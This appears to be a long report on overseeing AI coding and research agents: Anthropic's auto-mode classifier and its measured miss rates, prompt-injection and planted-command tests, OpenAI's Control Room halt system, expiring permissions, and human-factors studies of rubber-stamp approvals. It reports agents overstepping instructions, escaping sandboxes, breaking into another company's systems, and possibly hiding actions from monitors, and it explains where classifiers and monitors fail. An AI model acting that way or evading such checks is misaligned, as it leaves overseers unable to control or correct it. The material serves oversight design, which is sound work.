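Auto mode first applies the user's own rules, but ignores very broad permissions, such as one that allows every Python command. It then lets the agent read files and edit those in its working folder, with a few exceptions such as protected settings. Nearly everything else goes to the second model, called the classifier.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier with two stages. The first is a fast filter that either allows or blocks an action and leans towards blocking. If the filter blocks the action, the model reviews it again, this time reasoning before it decides. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. The agent therefore cannot use explanations to get an action approved, and hostile text on a web page cannot reach the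 classifier directly.

The classifier looks for actions that go beyond what the user authorised. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a batch of them from the shared server. In one internal case, an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, and the classifier blocked the agent's attempt to assign a role with full control of the cloud account.

According to Anthropic's documentation, a user can lift many blocks by approving the action in the conversation, but the message must name what makes the action dangerous. To approve a force-push, for example, the user must name the branch whose history the agent would overwrite. The classifier also applies instructions such as "don't push", but it may lose them when the software shortens a long conversation. A rule in the settings remains in force. Summer Yue lacked that protection when the OpenClaw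 agent lost an instruction to ask first.

After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way to do the task. Claude Code goes back to asking the person after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and auto mode resumes if the person approves the action. The person also decides whenever one of their own rules requires it. In an unattended run, the blocked action does not run, but the agent may carry on with other work. If Anthropic's server returns no verdict, Claude Code refuses the action.

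### The record of auto mode

On 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4%. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The fast filter alone missed 6.6% but wrongly blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions. Anthropic added the second stage, accepting more misses to get far fewer interruptions.

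In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. For instance, it treated "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the code's history. Improving how it detects dangerous commands would not fix this mistake.

Apollo Research then attacked the classifier with synthetic cases. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but that figure includes attacks that Apollo had shown to Anthropic. The attacks Apollo kept secret are a more informative test. Among those, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of the attacks the old version had caught. Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use.

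The comparison of flagged sessions looks the most impressive. Serious unrequested harm occurred in 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval, and the gap remained at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Users chose their own mode instead of being assigned one at random, which could distort the result, and so could the flagging. Suppose each mode produced ten harmful sessions, but the safety systems flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto-mode sessions, perhaps because blocked actions make a session more likely to be flagged. The rates of harm among flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the harm was identical. A randomised trial would assign the mode by chance and count the harm in all sessions, flagged or not.

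An outside test in April 2026 was much less favourable. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests that left the target or the acceptable risk unclear. Agents responded with 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81% of the unsafe ones. Over a third of the 253 never reached the classifier because they were edits to project files. When agents lacked the usual command for removing something, they often edited a file to get the same result.

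Even among the 160 actions that the classifier reviewed, it missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. With those rates in the formula, a 1% risk is still about 1% after approval, so the classifier's approval was worthless as evidence of safety on these requests. Ji and colleagues stress that their requests were deliberately ambiguous and that their result does not contradict Anthropic's 17%. They also tested an early version of the classifier. But vague requests are common, and a person who knows what they meant has the clearest advantage over the classifier on such requests.

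### The dispute over automated review

Supporters of automated review compare it with what people do in practice. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's equivalent for its coding agent, Codex. In the paper's illustration, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay inside a sandbox. The reviewer checks the other 720 and refuses seven, of which only three come back to the user. Manual approval would have interrupted somebody for all 720. The reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which the agent overstepped.

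The strongest argument for automated review is that constant prompts lead people to switch off protection altogether. OpenAI found a configuration file that always allowed Codex to launch another copy of itself without any checks. Without an automated reviewer, such users would realistically have no review at all. OpenAI's documentation calls automated review "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same.

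The developer Simon Willison, commenting a day after Anthropic's announcement, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval. But Willison still wants more independent evidence and prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. One worry is a software package that comes with routine-looking instructions but steals data when the agent runs it.

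Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested hidden harm of this kind with 102 tasks in which an ordinary command ran a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. In auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. They then replaced the classifier with a system that first runs the command in an isolated copy of the workspace and shows a reviewing model which files changed. Harm fell to 6.9%, and the system blocked only 2% of the safe twins.

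Critics also fear that a reviewer shares the blind spots of the agent it checks, especially if both are similar models from one company. This test does not settle this, because the agent and the reviewer came from different developers. The reviewer failed because it could not see what the command would do, and replacing it with a person who also saw only the command would not help. Wu and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the system, for example with a tool that behaves well until it has left the isolated copy.

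Trębacz and colleagues say their reviewer does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its aims, since such a model can write a request that looks harmless or act inside the sandbox, which the reviewer does not monitor. A person at a permission prompt would probably miss the deception too. Catching it requires other methods, such as monitoring the model's reasoning.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that as agents do more, the people who remain responsible lose the skill and awareness they need to intervene, and the cases that still reach them are the difficult ones. Someone who sees three requests in 10,000 may know little about the work that led to them. If developers also use approvals as a training signal, agents may learn to produce confident, easy-to-skim plans that tired people accept.

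This is a good argument for keeping people in the work, but not for showing them more prompts. Mitchell and colleagues treat expert attention as scarce and support automating checks that do not need human judgement. They disagree with the supporters mainly about whether better tools are enough. They think organisations must also provide breaks and regular practice without AI, and stop rewarding people for sheer output.

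Responsibility is the better reason to keep some decisions with a person. If an agent pays the wrong supplier, somebody has to explain why the payment went out, and "the classifier allowed it" is a poor explanation. Vorwerck quotes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode when working on live infrastructure because "you're still responsible for what happens". A person can meaningfully answer for a few payments and for the rules used to decide everything else, but not for 720 approvals given by reflex.

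Even with auto mode as the default, Anthropic still advises manual review of high-stakes changes to live systems. *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic's announcement of the first version, offered auto mode as a safer alternative to skipping all permission checks and recommended using it in isolated environments. Anthropic later acknowledged that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

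That advice helps only if people review carefully, and the planted-command study suggests they often don't. The prompts should therefore be rare and show what the change will do. In Claude Code, a user can write a rule that always sends certain commands to a person, even in auto mode. Under the documented order of checks, the person's decision then replaces the classifier's, so the classifier won't catch a careless approval. A team can add its own automated check that runs before the prompt. For a database change, that check could apply the change to a copy and show the person which tables and rows would disappear.

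## Making continued operation depend on renewed confirmation

A permission prompt pauses one action, but an agent may work for hours on actions that need no approval. To keep a person involved during that time, a team can have the agent's permission to run expire unless an overseer renews it. The team then has to choose what the system does when no confirmation arrives.

### Devices that act when nobody responds

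Railways began fitting dead-man's devices in the early twentieth century, as more drivers worked alone in the cab. The German version is called Sifa, short for *Sicherheitsfahrschaltung* ("safety driving circuit"). In its most common form, the driver holds down a pedal or button and must release it briefly at least every 30 seconds. If the driver misses the deadline, a light comes on, then a buzzer sounds, and a few seconds later the train brakes to a stop. At 160 km/h, a train whose driver dozes off with a foot on the pedal can travel more than a kilometre before the first warning.

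Ships use a slower device, the bridge navigational watch alarm. While the autopilot is steering, a light flashes every 3 to 12 minutes, and the officer on watch must press a button or move in front of a sensor. After 15 seconds without a response, an alarm sounds on the bridge. After another 15 seconds, it also sounds in the cabins of the captain and first officer, one of whom must go to the bridge to cancel it. If neither does so within 90 seconds to 3 minutes, depending on the ship, it also sounds where other crew members are likely to be.

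The train stops when nobody responds, while the ship keeps sailing as its alarm reaches more and more people. The difference makes sense because a train can usually brake safely wherever it is, but a ship without power may drift ashore or into other traffic. The ship's method also requires someone else on board who can take over. A company that leaves an agent running overnight with one engineer on call has no second person to wake, so an alarm alone is a poor default.

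### What a response proves

A response shows that something operated the device, but not that an alert person did. In 2003 a train driver had a heart attack at the controls near Waterfall, south of Sydney, and the driver's slumped body kept the deadman pedal pressed down. The train left the track on a curve and seven people died. Drivers have also defeated such devices on purpose. After a collision near Hinton, Canada, killed 23 people in 1986, the inquiry learned that some drivers held the pedal down with a worn-out brake shoe.

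Making the driver release the pedal at intervals stops them from holding it down with a brake shoe, but it doesn't always detect sleep. East Germany had several serious accidents in which the driver had fallen asleep but kept pressing and releasing the pedal. Its railway then introduced a new version, Sifa 86, which required the driver to acknowledge a light that came on at random times and distances, making it harder to respond by rhythm. Even so, pressing the button shows only that the driver noticed a light in the cab, and they may not have looked at the track. A ship's officer can likewise wave at a motion sensor without looking at the sea.

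Driver-assistance systems in cars have the same weakness. Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and keeps its distance but needs an attentive driver, long checked for attention mainly by measuring the turning force of hands on the wheel. In a fatal 2016 crash in Florida, the driver had used Autopilot for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car detected hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that turning force is a poor measure of whether a driver is engaged.

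An experiment by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety suggests that drivers learn what the check requires. The institute gave 14 people a Tesla for a month each, and they received nearly 3,900 attention reminders over some 12,000 miles on Autopilot. After the first week, the number of reminders that escalated beyond the first stage fell by 64%. But over the same month, the drivers became more likely to look away or take both hands off the wheel in the seconds around a reminder. They had learned to respond quickly and go back to what they were doing. The study was small, but its result is consistent with the accidents.

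An "Are you still there?" button would give an AI developer the same kind of evidence, and ChatGPT's watch mode has this limit too. A renewal can confirm a safe state only if the overseer has to answer a question that requires looking at the agent's work. For example, the screen could list the files the agent has changed since the last renewal, and the overseer would have to mark any that fall outside the task. Software can check the other conditions in the definition of the safe state, such as whether blocked connections are still blocked, and refuse the renewal if any condition isn't met.

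### Permissions that expire

An AI system's permission to act can be set to expire. When the overseer confirms that the system is in a safe state, the harness stores an end time. It checks the clock before each action, and once the end time has passed, it refuses all actions until the overseer confirms again. The system therefore stops even if nobody notices a problem or orders it to stop. Cloud providers already issue temporary passwords that expire this way after minutes or hours.

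OpenAI has built much of what this requires into Control Room, a central system for its research computers that it announced in November 2026. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes the steps. A research job first obtains an ID from Control Room, and any job in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case. Each time the job requests output from a model, it sends its ID to the inference engine, the software that runs the model. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If a monitor or a person has ended the job, the model produces no more output for it.

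If Control Room breaks down, the engines refuse every request, so a technical failure stops the work. But if humans say nothing, a job with a valid ID can keep running until a person or system orders it to stop. Control Room can therefore be used to stop running jobs, but it doesn't require humans to confirm that the jobs should continue. OpenAI could change that by giving each ID an expiry time, since the engines already request permission.

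A confirmation system that stops all work when it fails also creates pressure to bypass it. Railways let drivers isolate a faulty dead-man's device, but they usually seal the switch so that anyone can see if somebody has used it. An AI team could similarly allow a bypass that automatically notifies someone outside the team and expires after a set time.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

Renewals at fixed times use up the overseer's attention even when nothing has happened. The alternative is to let the agent run and require confirmation only after an alert. OpenAI's rule from August 2026 works this way. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a highest-priority alert goes to the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

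Suppose an alert arrives at 14:00. If the teams prove by 14:30 that a harmless test caused it, the work continues. If they find a real violation, or still don't know, they should pause the work. A team in the middle of an important training run will be tempted to wait for clearer evidence, and the deadline limits how long it can. But the work may continue for up to half an hour while people investigate.

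The August version depends on people to carry out the pause, so if nobody answers the alert, the model keeps running in breach of the rule. Under OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines, a training run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, according to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report from 华尔街见闻. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* likewise describes an alert that reaches a person on call and can pause the run before it does harm.

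Acknowledging an alert, however, proves about as much as pressing the Sifa pedal. If it also cancels the automatic pause, a responder can keep a dangerous run going just by opening the alert. The DNS breach of 20 September shows how this might happen. A person was soon reviewing the alert, but the run did not stop automatically, although OpenAI had expected it to. Somebody ended it by hand about two and a half hours later. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes the company as admitting to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped".

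A 30-minute limit should have removed that confusion. The limit would be more reliable if the clock kept running after someone acknowledged the alert, and only a written finding that the alert was false could stop it. If the clock reached 30 minutes, the software would send the halt order automatically.

### From halt order to halt

Control Room now prevents further model output within 35 seconds of receiving a halt order. The delay exists because the inference engines handle so many requests that they store each permission briefly instead of checking again immediately. OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay. The halt is built into the inference engines because researchers write and often change the code for their own jobs, so OpenAI cannot rely on every job having a working stop function.

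The 35 seconds start only when the stop order arrives. In the September case, the monitor took up to 15 minutes to raise the alert, a person took three minutes to respond, and the decision and shutdown took about 150 more. An instant halt would have shortened those 168 minutes very little if people had still hesitated for as long. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, a Spanish-language report, says the monitoring system can also order a job to stop without waiting for a person, depending on how serious the problem is. In those cases, the 35 seconds make up much more of the total time.

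A halt order also may not stop everything the agent has started. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the job's code may keep running after the model has lost permission to produce output. If the model's last command started a script that deletes 10,000 files, the script may still finish. The report also notes that OpenAI has not published how often it uses the halt or how many halts resulted from false alerts. Without these figures, outsiders cannot judge whether the system interrupts safe work too often or lets too much unsafe work continue.

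### Choosing the interval

The right interval between confirmations depends on how quickly harm can occur. Let *H* be the time from the first visible sign of trouble to harm that nobody can undo, *r* the time the overseer needs to review the work, and *s* the time needed to stop it. In the worst case, the sign appears just after a confirmation, and nobody looks again until the next one. The interval *T* therefore has to satisfy

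*T* < *H* − *r* − *s*

The table applies this to three imaginary tasks, allowing 30 minutes for the review and one minute for the stop. Since *H* is usually a guess, the last column uses about half the longest possible interval.

| What the agent does | *H* | Longest possible interval | Interval to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes old records that stay in a recycle bin for eight hours | 480 minutes | 449 minutes | About 3 hours 45 minutes |
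| Edits settings that other systems copy every hour | 60 minutes | 29 minutes | About 14 minutes |
| Handles customer files on a computer with internet access | 10 minutes | None | None |

The agent could send out all the customer files before a person could respond, so software has to stop it at the first sign of trouble. The overseer then decides whether it may resume. Removing the agent's internet access would be better still.

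The settings need about 34 renewals in an eight-hour day, which is a lot for an overseer who is supposed to think about each one. Responding as often as a train driver with Sifa would mean 960 renewals. People answer such frequent requests by habit, so a very short interval can produce worse checks than a longer one. Increasing *H* is often easier. If the recycle bin kept deleted records for a week instead of eight hours, one careful review a day would be enough.

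OpenAI's figures allow a rougher version of the calculation. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that a reviewing model checks frontier training runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work. Because a turn can last a long time, the company is moving towards checks no more than 30 minutes apart. It also aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of spotting a problem, and then gives staff 30 minutes to clear it. With the 35-second halt, this adds up to at most about 91 minutes, if the monitor recognises the problem at the first check and everyone meets their deadline.

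Ninety-one minutes would have been quick enough to prevent the worst outside harm in July 2026. In the replay of that incident described by Business Today, the alert came more than 30 hours before the agents broke into another company's systems. However, the agents had already left their sandbox by the time of the alert, and a more capable agent may need far less time. For the next model, *H* should therefore be based on the fastest harm that the agent could plausibly do with its present access, rather than on the 30 hours in this incident.

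### Designing a safe place to stop

Stopping can itself cause harm. In 1972 a Japanese train caught fire in the Hokuriku Tunnel, and the crew stopped at once, as the rules required. Thirty people died, many from the smoke, and the railway later changed its rule so that a burning train would continue out of the tunnel. Similarly, when a car's driver stops responding, stopping in the fast lane of a motorway may be more dangerous than continuing to the hard shoulder.

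An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, so aircraft designers had to find another default. Some light aircraft descend to a lower altitude if the pilot stops responding, in case a lack of oxygen is the cause. Since 2019, one cockpit system has been able to fly the aircraft to the nearest suitable airport and land it. Spacecraft that receive no command for a set time may enter a "safe mode", in which they protect themselves and wait. In each case, engineers decided in advance what state the machine should enter when nobody responds.

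An AI agent needs a similar plan for any task that it can leave half finished. Suppose it is moving a shop's customer records from an old table to a new one, deleting each from the old table as it goes. If its permission expires halfway through, neither table is complete, and the shop's website may fail for every customer. An overseer who knows this will hesitate to stop the agent, even with good reason to be suspicious.

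The team can avoid most of this by designing the task around its stopping points:

1. It divides the work into small batches that either finish completely or leave no trace. Databases have long offered such batches, called transactions. The agent copies a batch and checks it before anything disappears from the old table.
2. Before each batch, the harness compares the time left on the permission with the time the batch needs. If a batch takes four minutes and the permission expires in three, the agent does not start it.
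3. Ordinary software, not the model, carries out the stop. It cancels the unfinished batch, ends any scripts the agent has started, withdraws the agent's passwords and puts the website back on the old table. The model cannot do this once it has lost permission to produce output, and nobody should rely on a suspect model to clean up after itself.
4. The team rehearses the stop at an awkward moment, halfway through a batch. German train drivers must test the automatic braking of the Sifa before they use a train, for much the same reason.

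Some tasks, such as controlling equipment in a chemical plant, run for long stretches with no safe point to stop. If confirmation lapses during such a task, control should pass by default to a simpler system that can keep the plant steady, and an alarm should go to a person who can take over. If neither exists, the task is unsuitable for an agent whose permission can lapse, and probably for any agent.

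Stopping a training run is easier than stopping agents that customers depend on, because developers regularly save copies of the model and can continue from the last one. They lose time and computing power, but no customer is left with a half-finished account. OpenAI's experience with halting its research is therefore weak evidence about how safely a company could halt such agents.

### Restarting as a new confirmation

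After a stop, the earlier confirmation no longer applies, because the alert or missing response that caused the stop has put it in doubt. The system should stay off until an overseer confirms again that it is in a safe state, using evidence that addresses the reason for the stop. It should never restart merely because a set time has passed.

OpenAI stopped parts of its research several times between July and October 2026, after models escaped their test environments and reached systems they were not supposed to access. The table combines the company's August announcement with later news reports.

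| What OpenAI stopped | When | What it wanted before a restart |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models in research clusters, where jobs could run code or use tools with access to the internet | From July | A more limited and secure way to run code, then a separate check of each workload |
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Research environments that it had strengthened and attacked itself, and wider monitoring |
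| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August | Smaller runs that gave more evidence about the model's behaviour and the safeguards |
| Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Escape tests, repairs, and better monitoring and shutdown systems |

In the first of these pauses, OpenAI let some workloads resume under the new controls, while others needed further changes. It set the strictest requirements for its Astra models, which it thought might have reached a critical level of ability in cyberattacks, and for all other work related to cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that a significant number of these workloads were still paused in mid-August.

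Clearing workloads separately is slow, but it prevents a company from approving all of them because the case for one is convincing. It also lets the company choose which to clear first. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work to the new environments first, which is sensible because that work produces some of the evidence needed to decide on the rest. A safety experiment may still involve a dangerous model, so it needs the same checks as any other workload.

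The company tied these restarts to its requirements rather than to a date. Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said that staff would be unable to proceed for "as long as it takes to get there", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. This avoids the pressure of a deadline, provided that someone has written down what meeting the requirements involves. One condition for the largest run, "more evidence of alignment", is hard to check because reviewers could disagree about how much is enough.

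The evidence behind the October restart was more specific. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* describes how teams of AI agents attacked the research environments and found unknown software flaws and faulty settings that had allowed the agents to escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and tightened its network restrictions. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that the company put blocks in two independent layers, so that one faulty setting could no longer open a route to the internet.

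OpenAI concluded that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors. A difficult route could still exist, as could an easy one that would set off an alert, so the safe state still depends on people answering alerts and stopping the run in time. They had not done so promptly on the day the pause began, so the improvements to the shutdown system mattered as much as the network repairs.

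Outsiders had confirmed only part of this when training resumed. Three weeks later, on 22 October, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes. If a flaw could hide an agent's actions from the monitor, someone other than the team that fixed it should repeat the attack before training restarts.

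## Why confirmation turns into a formality

Overseers may confirm that an AI system is in a safe state without checking because their attention has failed, or because they lack the time, information or authority to refuse. The cause matters because rest may restore an overseer's attention but won't help if they have two seconds for each request. One way to tell is to imagine an alert expert doing the same job. If the expert would also have confirmed an unsafe system as safe, the organisation needs to change the job before it blames the overseer.

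Most research on attention concerns people watching radar screens, X-rays or computer warnings rather than AI agents. It still provides the best quantitative evidence on how each kind of failure works.

### Habituation to repeated warnings

Habituation is a weakening response to something that keeps happening without consequence. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) observed it in people who viewed security warnings in a brain scanner. People began to process the warnings less before they had any reason to be tired. Activity in the visual areas of their brains dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and kept falling after that. It fell less when the warning looked different each time.

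One study suggests that repetition makes clinicians less likely to accept reminders, more so than workload does. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed how 112 primary care clinicians responded to automatic reminders in patients' records. With each additional reminder per visit, the clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept one. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats. A heavy workload by itself had no clear effect, and clinicians did not become less responsive to newly introduced alerts over time.

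People heed some familiar warnings and ignore others. Akhawe and Felt (2013) examined more than 25 million warnings in two web browsers. Users clicked past fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malicious websites, but past 70% of Chrome's warnings about faulty security certificates. A certificate warning often has a harmless cause, such as an honest site letting its certificate expire, so many users have learned that nothing bad happens when they ignore it. Users of coding agents learn the same thing from most permission prompts.

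### Missing what is rare

People also miss a larger share of dangers when dangers are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained a tool, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did.

Some of these misses may have happened because people who had pressed "no" hundreds of times pressed it again just before noticing the tool. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people correct their last answer, and most of the effect disappeared. In later experiments by Wolfe's group with harder pictures, people failed to notice many of the rare targets even when they could correct their answers.

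The effect also appears among experts. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) gave radiologists 100 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. The radiologists missed 12% of the cancers when they read the mammograms in one session. They missed 30% when the researchers mixed the same images into several months of ordinary screening, in which fewer than one case in 100 is a cancer.

People who rarely find anything usually also raise fewer false alarms. This suggests they still notice much of what they did before but need stronger evidence to speak up. An overseer who has approved 2,000 harmless commands may notice something odd in the next one and still decide it is probably fine.

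### The decline of attention over time

During the Second World War, radar and sonar operators tended to miss faint signals late in their watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem with a blank clock face whose hand moved in equal steps and occasionally made a double jump. In results published in 1948, detection of the double jumps fell by 10 to 15% in the first half hour, then declined more slowly over the remaining hour and a half.

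Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) reviewed later studies and concluded that watching for rare signals is hard, stressful mental work, so boredom is probably not why people get worse at it over time. Researchers still disagree about what declines. In many experiments, false alarms fall together with detections, so the watchers may mainly have become more reluctant to report a signal. McCarley and Yamani (2021) found evidence of this reluctance, but also of poorer perception and of moments when people weren't paying attention at all.

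These results apply best to an overseer who watches an agent's actions live and has to spot a bad one as it happens. A permission prompt instead stops the agent until the overseer answers. When testers in Anthropic's planted-command study refused fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts, habituation and the rarity of dangerous commands probably mattered more than the hours they had spent at the screen.

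### Automation bias

An attentive overseer may still accept a bad proposal because a machine made it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit. Students without a computer aid responded to 97% of the events that needed action. Students with an aid that was usually right responded to only 59% of the events it failed to point out. When the aid recommended a wrong action, about 65% of responses followed the recommendation, although the instruments showed the error.

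Experience gives some protection against accepting wrong suggestions. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced radiologists gave the right answer 80% of the time, and the most experienced 82%. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time, and the most experienced 46%.

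People can see a danger and still not act on it. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30% of people let a partly automated car drive straight into an object on the road. In the published study, these drivers had their eyes on the object and their hands on the wheel, but they expected the car to deal with it. An overseer may likewise read an alarming command and assume that the agent has a good reason for it.

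### Pressure to keep work moving

Refusing to confirm has an immediate downside that everyone notices, while a wrong approval usually has no visible consequence. Airline landings show how strongly this can affect even people who are qualified to refuse. Most airlines require the crew to break off an approach and try again if the aircraft comes in too fast or too high. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, cites data showing that crews continued 97% of these unstable approaches.

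These pilots could see their instruments and had the authority to abandon the landing and try again. The figure doesn't show why they continued, but a second attempt takes extra fuel and time, and the pilots knew that nearly all such approaches end in a normal landing. Each safe landing also makes it easier to continue next time.

An overseer of an AI agent can be worse off than these pilots, because there are cases where better concentration would not help. An overseer who is shown only a build command cannot tell from the prompt whether the build contains a malicious component. An engineer whose manager wants the release tonight may be able to press "refuse" but unable to defend the delay tomorrow.

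### The crash at Bedford

On 31 May 2014, a Gulfstream G-IV jet ran off the end of a runway at Bedford, Massachusetts, and caught fire. All seven people on board died. The pilots had tried to take off with the gust lock on. This lock holds the rudder, elevators and ailerons still so that wind cannot damage them while the aircraft is parked. After starting the engines, the pilots should have checked that each of these surfaces moved fully in both directions. That check would have revealed the problem immediately.

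Using data from an onboard recorder, the NTSB found that the two pilots had skipped the full check before 98% of their previous 175 takeoffs. AIN's *NTSB Docket on Bedford Accident Details Crew Actions* (2015) reported a similar earlier count, with full checks on only two of 176 flights. On the night of the crash, the cockpit voice recorder picked up no mention of any checklist between boarding and the runway.

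Nobody could ask the pilots why, but the NTSB thinks "procedural drift" probably played a role. When people repeat a check for years and it never finds anything, they come to see it as unimportant, and skipping it becomes normal. If a crew leaves the lock on once in 10,000 flights, the chance that the check will catch this mistake even once in 175 flights is less than 2%.

The company had little chance of noticing the drift. The two pilots had flown almost exclusively with each other for years, and one of them was the chief pilot, responsible for making sure crews followed procedures. The manual warned that ignoring procedures could lead to dismissal, but nobody analysed the company's flight data. The company passed an outside safety audit in 2012, but the auditors did not observe the crew during a flight.

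The skipped check was one of several failures. A mechanism that should have kept the throttles almost closed while the lock was on let them move three to four times as far as intended. The pilots also waited too long to brake. They could have stopped on the paved surface if they had braked within about 11 seconds after the pilot flying first said that the lock was on.

The NTSB then asked a trade group, the National Business Aviation Association, to find out how common the omission was. NBAA's *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016) covers 143,756 flights by 379 aircraft between 2013 and 2015. Crews did only part of the check on 15.6% of flights and none of it on 2.0%. These operators were probably more careful than average, because only about 1% of business operators collected such flight data.

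News of the crash may have discouraged other pilots from skipping the check entirely, but it did not bring back the full check. The share of flights with no check fell from 2.8% before the crash to 1.5% afterwards, while partial checks did not become clearly less common. In the last three months of 2015, after the NTSB had published its final report, crews still failed to complete the check on 17.6% of flights, almost exactly the earlier average.

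### The surgical safety checklist

Before operating, surgical teams that use the World Health Organization's checklist confirm details such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation. *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (Haynes et al., 2009) reports a test of the checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. The study followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the complication rate from 11% to 7%.

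Ontario then encouraged all its hospitals to adopt surgical checklists, which allowed a much larger test under ordinary conditions. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared outcomes in the three months before and after adoption at 101 hospitals, with more than 100,000 procedures in each period. The risk-adjusted death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be due to chance, and the complication rate barely changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%.

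In Ontario, the odds of death were 9% lower after hospitals adopted the checklist, with a 95% confidence interval from 20% lower to 3% higher. That range is consistent with a modest benefit, but not with a fall of nearly half like the one in the eight hospitals.

One explanation is that many Ontario surgical teams filled in the safety checklist without doing the checks. Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues interviewed 51 nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists for *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* (2014), and found that teams used the checklist inconsistently and often recorded it as complete when it wasn't. Lucian Leape, a patient safety expert at Harvard, also doubted hospitals' own reports of full compliance, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*.

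The earlier study may also have overstated the benefit. Its eight hospitals had joined a safety programme and knew researchers were collecting their results. The study had no comparison group, so other improvements that year could have contributed. The hospitals' death rate was also twice as high as Ontario's at the start, which left more room for improvement. Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* describes a debate about whether the checklist itself saved lives or the change in culture that came with it did.

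Comparing operations with complete and incomplete checklists does not easily settle this. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* cites a study in which teams complied poorly in urgent cases and with sicker patients. Those patients are more likely to die anyway, so a completed checklist will look protective even if it does nothing.

A Norwegian trial avoided this problem. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015) introduced the checklist to different surgical specialties in random order, and complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Together with the interviews, this suggests that the checklist can work when staff learn to use it properly, but that requiring everyone to use it does not ensure that they will. For AI, the comparable mistake would be to require a signature on every go/no-go check and treat the signatures as evidence that people had studied the test results.

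### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, handled this review for certain tests and treatments. A system called PxDx checked whether the diagnosis on each claim was on a list of those that justified the procedure. If it wasn't, the system sent the claim to a company doctor to be denied. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

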